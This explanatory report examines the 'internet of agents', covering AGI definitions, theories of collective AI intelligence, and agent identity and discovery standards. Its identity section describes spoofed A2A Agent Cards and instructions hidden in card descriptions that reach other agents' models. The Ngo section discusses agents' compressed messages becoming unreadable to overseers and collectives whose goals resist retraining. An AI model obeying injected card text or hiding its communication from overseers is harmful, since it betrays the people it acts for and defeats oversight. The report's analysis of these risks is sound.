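# The internet of agents: how many AI agents might coordinate, and whether together they could be a general intelligence

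## AI agents, general intelligence and the idea of an internet of agents

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. An internet of agents is an open network in which agents built and owned by different parties can find one another, exchange messages and delegate work. Parts of such a network exist in late 2026, mostly as software standards and early deployments.

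Some researchers expect general intelligence to appear first in an internet of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses the term "patchwork AGI" for general intelligence in a network whose agents are not generally intelligent individually. *From AGI to ASI*, by another Google DeepMind group (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations.

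### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. On its own it can explain how to book a flight but cannot book one, because it has no access to an airline's website. It also keeps nothing of an exchange unless someone feeds the text back in. An ordinary program around the model supplies what is missing. Suppose the goal is a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under 200 euros. The program then runs a loop:

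1. It gives the model the goal, a list of available tools (a flight search, a calendar, a payment form) and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model writes the next step, usually a request to use one tool with particular inputs, such as a search for Friday flights.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The program calls the model again with the longer record. The loop ends when the model reports success, when the program reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person steps in.

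The record serves as short-term memory, and the amount of text the model can read at once limits its length. For longer jobs, the agent writes notes to a file or database and looks them up later. Each result can change the plan. If every Friday flight costs 260 euros, for example, the next step may be to search for flights on Thursday night. According to Zhu (2026), in *The Internet of Agentic AI*, this combination of memory, planning and tool use distinguishes current agents. Earlier software agents followed rules and plans that programmers wrote by hand, and they often coped badly with uncertainty and rapid change.

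One model can drive very different agents, depending on the tools and instructions supplied by the surrounding program, which engineers call the scaffolding. Tomašev and colleagues point out that scaffolding that builds in the routines of one field, such as law or accounting, tends to improve an agent's work there and may weaken it elsewhere. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore specialize in different things.

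### Several agents and an orchestrator

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents working on the same task or in the same environment, whoever owns them. The agents need not share a goal. Zhu includes both robot teams with a common objective and markets, where the participants' interests partly conflict. In either case, each agent usually sees and acts on only part of the situation.

Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and assembles the results. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the role with a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, computes trends from those figures. Agent A then writes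 the summary.

In this example, they say, the group has an ability that no member has. This is because the example gives each agent a different skill. A single agent with search, document parsing and code execution might write the same report, and dividing the work would then need some other advantage, such as being faster or cheaper. There are reasons to think it sometimes would have one. Zhu notes that errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, and that one agent may struggle to plan, execute and monitor at the same time.

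An orchestrator can be a fixed script that always sends filings to the same document reader, or an agent that chooses its helpers as it works. Only the agent can use a helper that did not exist when the programmer wrote the system.

### What counts as general intelligence

The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, began as a name for a field of study. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for a book about machines that could do many different things, at a time when most AI programs did only one. People soon began asking when AGI would arrive, so they needed to define it.

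Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg similarly describes "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". His definition leaves out physical work, and it makes sense to do the same for a network of software. This report therefore uses AGI to mean an AI system that can perform any cognitive task people can routinely perform.

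Legg places the bar there because a system below it still fails at things that almost anyone can do, and a much higher bar would exclude many people whom we regard as generally intelligent. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physical theories and composing great symphonies.

He also proposes a two-stage test. First, the system attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which typical human performance is known. If it fails any of them, it fails the test. If it passes them all, a team of people spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may inspect the system's internals. The system qualifies only if the team finds no such task.

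Both definitions concern breadth, so excellent results in one field do not make up for failure at an ordinary task in another. This matters when judging the AI of late 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. Agents also handle much longer jobs than they did a year earlier. When Tomašev and colleagues set out their hypothesis, they put the limit for most models at software tasks that would take a person under three hours. The evaluation organisation METR updated its measurements in November 2026. The new limit for the best models is about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

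AI models are further behind on work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on the group's own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Such expert work demands more than Legg's minimum, so these failures alone do not rule out minimal AGI. They do show that ability remains uneven, which is why a network of complementary agents is appealing.

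### Three uses of the phrase "internet of agents"

Writers use "internet of agents" to mean a particular piece of research software, programmes that build shared infrastructure, or an open ecosystem that does not yet fully exist.

The research software came from a group led from Tsinghua University. Chen, You and colleagues (2025), in *Internet of Agents*, set out to remove three limits of earlier multi-agent systems:

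- Most frameworks accepted only agents written for that framework, which shut out agents from other developers.
- Nearly all of them simulated the whole group on a single device, whereas real agents may run on many machines in different places.
- Programmers had fixed in advance who talked to whom, how agents formed groups and when the work moved from one stage to the next.

The design resembles a messaging app. A central server keeps a register of agents, and a small wrapper program connects each agent to it. When an agent joins, its wrapper adds a description of what the agent can do. An agent with a task can search the register for partners and open a group chat with them. One agent speaks at a time, and a language model chooses the next speaker and the next phase: discussing, assigning a task while the others wait, assigning a task while the discussion continues, pausing for results,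 or concluding.

An agent that receives part of the task can search again and open a smaller chat, so teams can nest inside teams. This limits the number of communication channels. If all *n* members of a team talk to each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine agents. Three groups of three have three pairs each, and a chat among the three group leaders adds three more, making 12 in total, but information then passes between groups only through the leaders.

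Chen and colleagues tested the system on models of the GPT-4 generation, so the scores are now out of date. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web search, calculation and other tools, the system used four simple agents with one tool each and answered 40.0% correctly. AutoGen, an existing multi-agent framework, scored 39.4%, a difference of one question out of 165. The results were clearer on 153 open-ended requests, for which the researchers connected two agents built by outside developers, AutoGPT and Open Interpreter. With GPT-4 as the judge, the combined system beat AutoGPT alone in 76.5% of cases and Open Interpreter alone in 63.4%.

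In a third experiment, agents running on the older GPT-3.5 answered factual questions using two sources, Wikipedia and Google. When one agent could read only Wikipedia and the other only Google, the pair averaged 61% correct across four question sets. When both agents could read both sources, they averaged 65%. GPT-3.5 alone scored 48%. Sharing all the information gave the best results, but in an open network, owners will often have reasons not to share it.

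These experiments showed that agents built by different developers could join one system and divide work. A single research team installed and ran everything, so the experiments did not involve different owners.

The infrastructure programmes address the problem of ownership. NANDA ("Networked AI Agents in Decentralized Architecture") started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT Media Lab's *Nanda* page describes billions of specialised agents that work together and transact on people's behalf. In their talk *The Agentic Web*, NANDA's leaders Raskar and Gorskikh (2026) describe a more modest starting problem, which is how someone who has built an agent can put it on the open web so that other people's agents can find it and work with it.

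AGNTCY is an industry project that addresses much the same problem. Outshift, the part of Cisco that created it, uses "Internet of Agents" to mean infrastructure that would let any agent work with any other, regardless of who built them or where they run. Cisco released the code in March 2025 and gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a neutral host, that July. The Linux Foundation (2025) lists four components: discovery, identity, messaging, and tools for observing what agents do. It counted more than 65 supporting companies at the time, and Outshift puts the 2026 membership at nearly 150.

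Those numbers measure support for common standards, not how often one company's agent hires another's. Several of the uses that Outshift describes, such as video monitoring at transport hubs, do not require agents to work with unfamiliar agents. Its Webex example comes closer to that, because developers can publish agent services in a shared directory, though customers' administrators still set the rules. The standards are also unfinished. Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*, reported that in June 2026 a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published a draft specification for how agents find and verify tools online.

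Zhu, an engineer at New York University, uses the phrase "Internet of Agentic AI" in the widest sense, for an open ecosystem of different kinds of agents that discover one another, negotiate who does what and work together. These agents can run on anything from data centres to phones and factory robots. He contrasts this with an ordinary multi-agent system, where a bounded set of agents operates in a shared environment.

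In one of Zhu's scenarios, a hospital's diagnostic agent identifies a patient who needs treatment that the hospital cannot provide. The agent finds radiology, insurance, scheduling and specialist agents at other organisations. They agree on responsibilities, form a temporary coalition and arrange the treatment. They also monitor progress and can change the coalition if circumstances change. Zhu uses the scenario to illustrate a design, so it is not evidence that hospitals can already work this way.

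### Which networks qualify

The infrastructure programmes and Zhu's ecosystem have four features in common, and together these separate an internet of agents from other groups of agents.

The agents have different owners. A single owner could set every goal, read every message and shut the whole group down. The agents can also discover partners. Otherwise they could use only the connections that a programmer had set up beforehand, which is how companies have linked their computer systems for decades. They must also delegate tasks, because agents that only exchange posts on a forum are not dividing any work. New agents can join and old ones can leave without anyone redesigning the system, though participants may still have to follow common rules or prove their identity.

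A coding product with sub-agents lacks two of these features. When a user asks for a change to a program, an orchestrator sends one sub-agent to search the existing code, another to write the change and a third to test it. The orchestrator delegates extensively and may create a dozen more sub-agents for a large job, but they all belong to one product, and no outside agent can join. Hylak (2026) makes the same distinction in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, which defines agent-to-agent communication as communication between products and explicitly excludes sub-agents. The classification would change if the orchestrator could look up another company's security-testing agent and hire it for the final check.

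The travel assistant from the beginning of this section can meet all four conditions. Suppose the trip to Lisbon also requires a seat on a small regional ferry, and the assistant has no tool for booking one. It searches a directory and finds a booking agent run by a firm that neither the traveller nor the assistant's developer has dealt with. The two agents agree on the task and a price, and the booking agent returns a ticket. If another firm's agent later offers the same service for less, the assistant can switch to it.

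Real cases can fall in between. Hylak reproduces a September 2026 post by a user who had asked his personal agent to get a Netflix code from his sister's agent. Both agents ran on the same commercial product but acted for different people, so it is debatable whether they had different owners. For trust and conflicts of interest, the person an agent acts for may matter more than the company whose servers it runs on. However, the user already knew his sister, so the exchange did not require finding a stranger.

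A thousand copies of one model inside one company form a very large multi-agent system but not an internet of agents, because the company owns every copy and decides which ones to admit. This would be true even if the company gave the copies an internal directory and let them bid for tasks. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of a single base model may be less likely than unrelated agents to pursue conflicting goals. If each copy belonged to a different firm, and the copies could find and hire one another, they would form an internet of agents even though they all ran the same model.

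## How a network of agents differs from a single general intelligence

Calling an internet of agents a general intelligence means claiming both that the network can do enough to count as AGI and that this ability belongs to the network as a whole. A telephone system links millions of intelligent people, but nobody calls the system itself intelligent. Both claims are in doubt for a network, but only the first is for a single AGI, which one organisation builds and runs as one system. The main accounts of distributed intelligence treat the two claims very differently.

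### Five accounts of distributed intelligence

The oldest of these ideas is the "global brain", in which people and computers connected by the internet form something like a brain. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), Weinbaum and Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels mention the popular belief that the internet will one day "awaken" as a conscious being, but their own proposal is more abstract. They start from a definition by Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They object that this definition assumes an agent with a fixed boundary and ready-made goals, in an environment whose possible behaviour is already settled. Real agents acquire their boundaries and goals gradually, often while interacting with other agents that are doing the same. Giving an agent every possible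 goal would not solve this, because actions that serve some goals defeat others.

Weinbaum and Veitas use "open-ended intelligence" for the earlier process, in which a network of interacting parts organises itself until distinct agents, problems and goals appear. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk, because the learning begins before anything the baby says is clear. The idea draws attention to how stable teams and purposes form, which the other accounts mostly skip. But it is hard to use as a test. They concede that nobody can speak of the concept clearly, and it is difficult to name a self-organising network that it would exclude.

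The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a more definite standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, he uses that term for a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any person, machine or group today across many general fields. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* adds that such a system is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Bostrom's comparison includes the human organisations of the early twenty-first century, so his threshold is far above AGI. His definition concerns only performance, so the members could be alike or different, and could have one owner or thousands.

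*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the tasks AI systems perform, such as translating, recognising images and planning routes. Engineers build complex services by combining narrower ones, some of which coordinate the rest. Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It is general because it includes the service of developing new services. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the system can build one that does it, so its range keeps growing although no component has to be general.

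Drexler argued that AI will reach this point because advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research and development. AI would therefore automate its own development without any single system rewriting itself. In this picture, an agent is one kind of product among others. A translation service might know more psychology, history and chemistry than any person but use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler also denied that a system of rational agents must behave like one rational agent with a single overall aim. His account is partly a recommendation, because he thought building AI this way would be safer. However, he listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole system as a subject for further study.

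The members are much more capable in the "collective AGI" that the AI researcher Richard Ngo described in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He contrasted it with both CAIS and a single AGI whose modules a developer trains together on one objective. Each member of a collective AGI is generally intelligent by itself and might have large-scale goals of its own. The members are fairly similar and may start as identical copies, so they can exchange roles. Ngo compared the collective to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. Humans took over the world because millions of them accumulated culture together, though no individual was clever enough to do it alone. He expected AI collectives even if a developer trained only one AGI, because the developer would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned.

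In the patchwork AGI of Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, no member is generally intelligent on its own. The members have complementary skills and tools, and they send each task to whichever agent can do it best. If no agent can do a task, they divide it, reframe it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in this sense as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents. They name Drexler's model as a precedent, but they worry most about a network that nobody planned, because developers who build a modular system on purpose can also build in safeguards. They would still count a network with some human members as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

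Researchers could give a single AGI a standard set of tests. It might be unclear when a patchwork AGI had arrived, because its skills could accumulate slowly, although a better orchestrator could also make the network suddenly more capable. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

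| Account | Are the members general? | Are they alike? | Who owns them? | Is there a common goal? | Is there a clear boundary? | Is there a moment of arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AGI, for comparison | No separate members, only modules | No | One organisation | Yes, in the usual picture | Yes | Yes, if it passes agreed tests |
| Open-ended intelligence (Weinbaum and Veitas) | Not required | Not required | Left open | Not at first; goals form through interaction | No; boundaries form gradually | No |
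| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Left open | Left open | Left open | Not required | Assumed | Yes, a very high threshold |
| Comprehensive AI Services (Drexler) | Not required; most are specialised | No | Left open | No; each service has its own task | Yes for a service, less so for the whole | No; coverage grows step by step |
| Collective AGI (Ngo) | Yes | Fairly, perhaps identical | Left open | Not necessarily, but they cooperate | Assumed, though disputed | AGI arrives with the first member |
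| Patchwork AGI (Tomašev and colleagues) | No | No, their skills differ | Usually many parties | Not required | No | Perhaps not |

Cutting every connection between the members would split Ngo's collective AGI into many general intelligences, each slower or less knowledgeable than the group, but it would leave no general intelligence in a patchwork AGI, whose generality depends on the connections.

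### Whether a collective would be safer

Ngo compared four properties of a collective AGI with those of a single AGI that could do the same amount of high-level work, such as scientific research.

People might find a collective easier to understand than a single AGI, because its members need a shared language, whereas the modules of a single AGI may have developed private ways of exchanging information. Members could still send each other data at enormous rates, so Ngo suggested limiting their bandwidth. A reader replied that this could make the messages harder to understand, because agents with little bandwidth have a reason to compress what they send, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who cannot decompress it.

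The collective would also be more flexible, since it could redesign its rules for working together. Ngo expected the modules of a single AGI to fit together more rigidly but more efficiently. He thought a human with a brain twice the usual size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating. The same reader, however, saw no evidence that an AGI's internal structure must be hard to change.

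A collective's goals look harder to change than a single AGI's. A developer can retrain one AGI on a new objective, but when a group succeeds or fails together, it is difficult to tell how much each member contributed. An agent that starts learning a useful skill may at first get in the others' way and lower the group's reward, so training teaches it to give up the skill. An internet of agents is harder still to change because nobody has the right to retrain every member.

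Ngo was least sure about agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals of its own. Agents with different goals might work against each other, making the network less goal-directed. Competition among them might also push the network towards dangerous behaviour, as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

Ngo concluded that how the individual members were trained would matter most, and that for a given training method it was unclear which form to prefer. He argued by analogy and offered no experiments. His arguments also assume that the members are already general, so they only partly apply to a patchwork.

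### Group agents and markets

Tomašev and colleagues mention two ways in which agents could form a larger whole. They could form a group agent, as people do in a company, or they could interact in a system like a financial market. The distinction comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent of any kind:

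- It has states that represent how things are, which play the role of beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the role of desires or goals.
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. List argues that a company does too. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and political scientists do the same with states. If nobody can explain an organisation's behaviour without doing this, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has goals and beliefs. The argument does not extend to every group. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and in List's view neither are workers on strike, even though they act together and share an intention. But a group can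 be an agent even if its members disagree.

List points to mathematical results that show why a group's "beliefs" can't simply be defined as the majority view of its members. Suppose three AI agents run a purchasing department and will sign a contract only if the price is fair, the supplier is reliable and the deadline is realistic.

| | Fair price? | Reliable supplier? | Realistic deadline? | Sign? |
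|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the department followed the majority in every column, it would accept all three conditions for signing and still refuse to sign, which would be inconsistent. It therefore needs another rule. If it votes only on the conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it signs a contract that every member would reject. Its decision then depends on the members' views about the conditions, and not directly on their views about signing.

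Philosophers known as eliminativists think that talk of group agents is a useful fiction. *Groups as fictional agents* approaches the dispute through parsimony, the principle that we should credit a system with no more of a mind than we need to understand its behaviour. In the purchasing example, the three sets of votes and the rule explain everything, so the example alone does not refute the eliminativist. With a large network, the issue becomes partly practical. If we removed several agents and the network reached the same result another way, we could predict more from its goal than from a list of its members.

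A market fails the second of List's conditions. Prices combine what many traders know, so a wheat price might count as something like a belief about scarcity. But the market itself has no aim for wheat. The outcome follows from all the traders' aims together, even if no trader wanted it.

A network can therefore have generality or agency without having both. A market of specialised AI agents might be able to do any cognitive task without having a goal of its own. Five narrow agents that run a vending business under a common plan might form a group agent but be unable to do other tasks, such as writing a decent letter. A patchwork AGI could be a group agent or a market with no goal of its own. Neither form implies consciousness. List (2018) tentatively argued in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that even genuine group agents have no conscious experience.

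### A company, a router, a thousand copies and a market

**A human company** is the most familiar case. List would call it one agent, and he regards group agents as a special kind of AI that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. In Bostrom's terms it is a collective intelligence but not a superintelligence. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer on his categories, notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but could not program an operating system in one minute, however many people it employed. The company resembles Ngo's collective AGI, and is not a patchwork AGI, because each employee is generally intelligent before joining.

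**A router in front of a dozen models** reads each request and passes it to the most suitable model. Suppose the models can together do every ordinary cognitive task, but no single model can do them all. This system easily fits Drexler's account, because the router is a service that coordinates other services, although full CAIS would also need a way to develop new ones. Ngo's account excludes it because the models are neither general nor alike. List's conditions probably exclude it too, if the router keeps no plan and only forwards requests.

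Under the patchwork account, the answer is less certain. Tomašev and colleagues' description of patchwork AGI includes sending each task to the most skilled agent, as the router does. But their suggested sign that patchwork AGI has arrived is that the network solves tasks no member can solve alone. A pure router never does this, because one model completes each task from beginning to end. The router does add breadth, which would help it on Legg's test for minimal AGI, but the test would also expose its weakness at work that needs several skills at once. If a request calls for both legal judgment and a long calculation, and no single model is good at both, the router can't send it to a model that would do all of it well. An orchestrator that can split the request might succeed. If one company owns the router and all the models, it can test, change or switch off the whole network, so for most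 practical purposes the network is a single system.

**One model run as a thousand copies** is the case Ngo had in mind, if the model is general. If it is not, the copies share its gaps. Adding copies would get more work done, but not more kinds of work unless someone gave them different tools, instructions or training. So a thousand identical copies are a poor candidate for a patchwork AGI. Bostrom would judge the copies only by their combined performance, while List would judge them by how they are organised. Copies answering unrelated users are like the pedestrians on the street, but copies that maintain one plan and revise it together could be one agent.

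The reader who questioned Ngo's point about bandwidth also doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and several, but offered two possible tests. The first is whether the parts have different ultimate goals, so that we need game theory to describe how they deal with each other. The second is whether two sets of computers would both still pursue goals if we cut every cable between them. If the answer is yes, there are several AIs. A thousand copies with the same goal are one AI by the first test and many by the second.

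A market of rival agents has no common plan, so it is not a group agent. Tomašev and colleagues would still accept it as a patchwork AGI if it were general enough, and they say a patchwork AGI could emerge without a central orchestrator. Bostrom's definition does not exclude it either. Drexler allows for rivalry in his model and considers competition between services a safety advantage, but he would resist calling the market one mind. Ngo's account fits such a market less well, because he proposes treating a group as one AGI when its members cooperate.

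It is hard to test whether such a market is intelligent, because someone has to submit the task, choose among the bids, pay, and combine the results. If a human customer does most of that, part of the intelligence is the customer's. The case for calling the market itself intelligent is much stronger if a customer can state a goal in ordinary language and the agents do the rest.

### A single model that seems to argue with itself

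A network is hardest to tell apart from a single intelligence when there is only one model. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the text often reads like a discussion, with questions, objections and changes of mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models built from the same base models, on 8,262 problems. A separate language model judged the text. On the same problems and at similar lengths, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's text to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

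Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style helps, using a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They strengthened a pattern of the model's internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

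They also trained a small model on such puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers and proper formatting. Questions and disagreements became more common anyway. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy after 40 training steps compared with 28%. A model without this initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one.

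These results are good evidence that a back-and-forth style of reasoning improves accuracy on puzzles like these, but weaker evidence that the model contains several thinkers. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its work much more often, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the gain to that. A person working alone who writes "wait, that can't be right" is checking too. A language model counted the different "voices" after being asked to look for them. It did well on transcripts of human debates, but those really had several speakers, so this cannot show that text from one model does too. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

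Two members of that team, Evans and Agüera y Arcas, go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay with the design theorist Benjamin Bratton. They describe what happens inside a reasoning model as "a community conversation", and think the familiar picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and in that sense the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to grow in the same way, "like a city", with agents that copy themselves, hand out subtasks and merge the results.

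On this view, a company, a thousand copies of a model and a single reasoning model are all societies. This helpfully corrects the idea that a mind must be indivisible. But if every capable mind is a society, calling an internet of agents a society does not distinguish it from a single AGI.

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for signs of eight reasoning roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, inside four models. For each role, they recorded a model's internal activity when it was told to behave that way and when it was told not to, and used the difference as a marker. They then tracked the markers while the models answered multiple-choice questions. The roles came and went in a sensible order, with an "interpreter" strongest at the start and an "arbiter" at the end. But the eight markers overlapped so much that they amounted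 to only about two to four independent ones. They helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than randomly chosen markers. When the researchers used the findings to steer the models, accuracy improved in three of them and fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth.

Herrmann and colleagues' result shows that a pattern resembling a role need not be a separate agent, and they say themselves that "polylogue" does not imply distinct agents or voices. The result is not a failed replication of Kim and colleagues' work, because the two studies used different roles and mostly different models.

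Most of the accounts treat a reasoning model as one system. In Ngo's scheme it is a single AI, general or not, because one training process shaped all its parts together. It is not a patchwork, because the voices in its reasoning have no separate tools, owners or existence outside the text. List's conditions also point to one agent at most, because the voices serve one task and end with it. The model also counts as one system under the cable test, because there is no cable to cut between the voice that proposes an idea and the one that objects. Weinbaum and Veitas might hesitate to call it one system, because they do not accept fixed boundaries.

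Training can also turn several agents into one. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate problems in mathematics, medicine and other fields. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, giving priority to cases where an agent had corrected its own mistake after criticism. They then trained single, mostly smaller models on this reasoning. The trained models scored 4.8% higher on average than before, and only slightly below a real group debate. The average gain was smaller, 1–3%, on kinds of problem outside the training data.

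Luo and colleagues used identical agents that exchanged only arguments in their main experiments, and left tool use for later work. Agents in an open network also differ in what they are allowed to do. A hospital's agent can read patient records, and a bank's agent can move money. Training one model on transcripts of their conversations would not give it permission to do either, so an internet of agents could remain a group even if a single model learned to reason as well as all of its members.

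## How agents find one another, exchange messages and share work

A patchwork AGI would get its generality from the connections between its member agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of shared standards may move a network towards general capability as much as better individual agents do. These standards, called agent protocols, set out how agents describe themselves, exchange messages, use tools or make payments. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give a task to another.

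Their example of a financial report shows what such standards have to do. Agent A needs news and company filings from Agent B, figures from Agent C and calculations from Agent D. If one firm owned all four agents, a programmer could write the addresses of B, C and D into A's code. But if A belongs to an investment adviser and the others belong to three different firms, A has several problems to solve before it can start writing the report.

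| Layer | A's problem | Main standard or proposal in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this really the firm's agent? | Signed A2A cards, decentralised identifiers, NANDA |
| Discovery | Who can do this, and at what address? | A2A cards for known firms; NANDA, the Agent Network Protocol and AGNTCY for others |
| Messaging | What form should the request take? | A2A |
| Delegation and task status | Has the work started, stalled or finished? | A2A |
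| Tool access | How does an agent use a database or run code? | MCP |
| Shared memory | What do the other agents already know? | Left to the participants |
| Checking of results | Is the work correct? | Left to the participants |

### Identity

An agent's name is of little use if a stranger can copy it, so owners usually protect it with a digital signature. The owner keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the owner signed a document and that nobody has changed it since.

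A2A uses signatures to protect the Agent Card, a file in which an agent describes itself. The second part of Ghumare's guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes two attacks on these cards. An attacker can copy a trusted firm's card and change only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. An attacker can also hide instructions in a card's description, which is passed to the language model of any agent that reads the card. Checking the signature against the trusted firm's key exposes the first attack but does not prevent the second, because attackers can sign their own malicious cards.

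A valid signature also does not show that the signer is honest or competent. Jimenez, Feng and colleagues at Ericsson compared discovery methods in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (2026) and found that most assume the two sides have already established trust some other way. The certificate behind a secure website shows who controls the web address, but nothing about the agent running there.

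Agents are easier to identify inside one company. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID automatically adds agents built with certain Microsoft tools to the customer's directory, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). For agents that deal with outsiders, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends extending login standards that websites already use. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, instead gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name tied to a public key.

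On 4 November 2026, a forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, launched a platform for registering agents' identities and looking them up. Science and Technology Daily's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) reports that the platform handles identity codes, lookups across domains and trusted connections between agents. The forum also published an initiative calling for open, non-discriminatory international standards, and a self-regulation pact with eight measures. The newspaper gives no technical specification, so it is unclear whether an agent registered there could prove its identity to one that relies on A2A or NANDA. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told the forum that agents keep learning and can call other agents, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible. A registry can identify the first agent in such a chain without settling who is responsible for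 a later agent's mistake.

### Discovery

If the adviser already knows the firm that runs B, discovery is simple, because an A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed place on its owner's website. The card lists the agent's skills with sample requests, the kinds of input it accepts, its network addresses and how to log in. A downloads the card and uses the first listed type of connection that A supports.

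This doesn't help if the adviser has never heard of the firm. NANDA, the project that began at MIT, tries to solve this by separating an agent's name from the details that change. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index with records of at most 120 bytes. Each signed record contains little more than the agent's identifier and the location of a longer document called AgentFacts, which lists the agent's abilities and current addresses. The owner can update this document without changing the index. An address might be valid for six hours or, if the agent moves often, 30 seconds. Outside organisations can sign particular claims in the document and revoke them later. A company can list all its agents in the index, or only itself and send visitors to its own agent store.

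Small records keep the index fast but also limit searching, as Raskar and colleagues acknowledge. A can use NANDA to look up B's current address from B's name, but needs another service to learn that B exists.

The Agent Network Protocol works more like a web search engine. Owners publish descriptions of their agents on their websites, and an indexing service collects them or accepts submissions. AGNTCY's directory, which runs on many connected servers, sorts agents by skill, using 15 broad categories and more than 100 specific skills. A could search the directory for the skill it needs and receive a list of matching records and the servers that hold them. Jimenez and colleagues consider this the most complete distributed directory in their survey, but it does not directly index A2A's cards or MCP's equivalent.

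Each project describes agents in its own format, so a directory built for one often cannot read another's entries. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability* (2026) introduced the AI Catalog project in May, which keeps the existing formats and adds a common list. Each entry gives an item's identifier, type and location, and a program opens the items whose types it supports. Another draft standard, Agentic Resource Discovery, would let agents search such lists. In an example from AGNTCY's *AI Catalog over Directory* (2026), the entry for a weather agent includes typical requests such as "5-day forecast for Seattle", which a search service could compare with what an agent is looking for.

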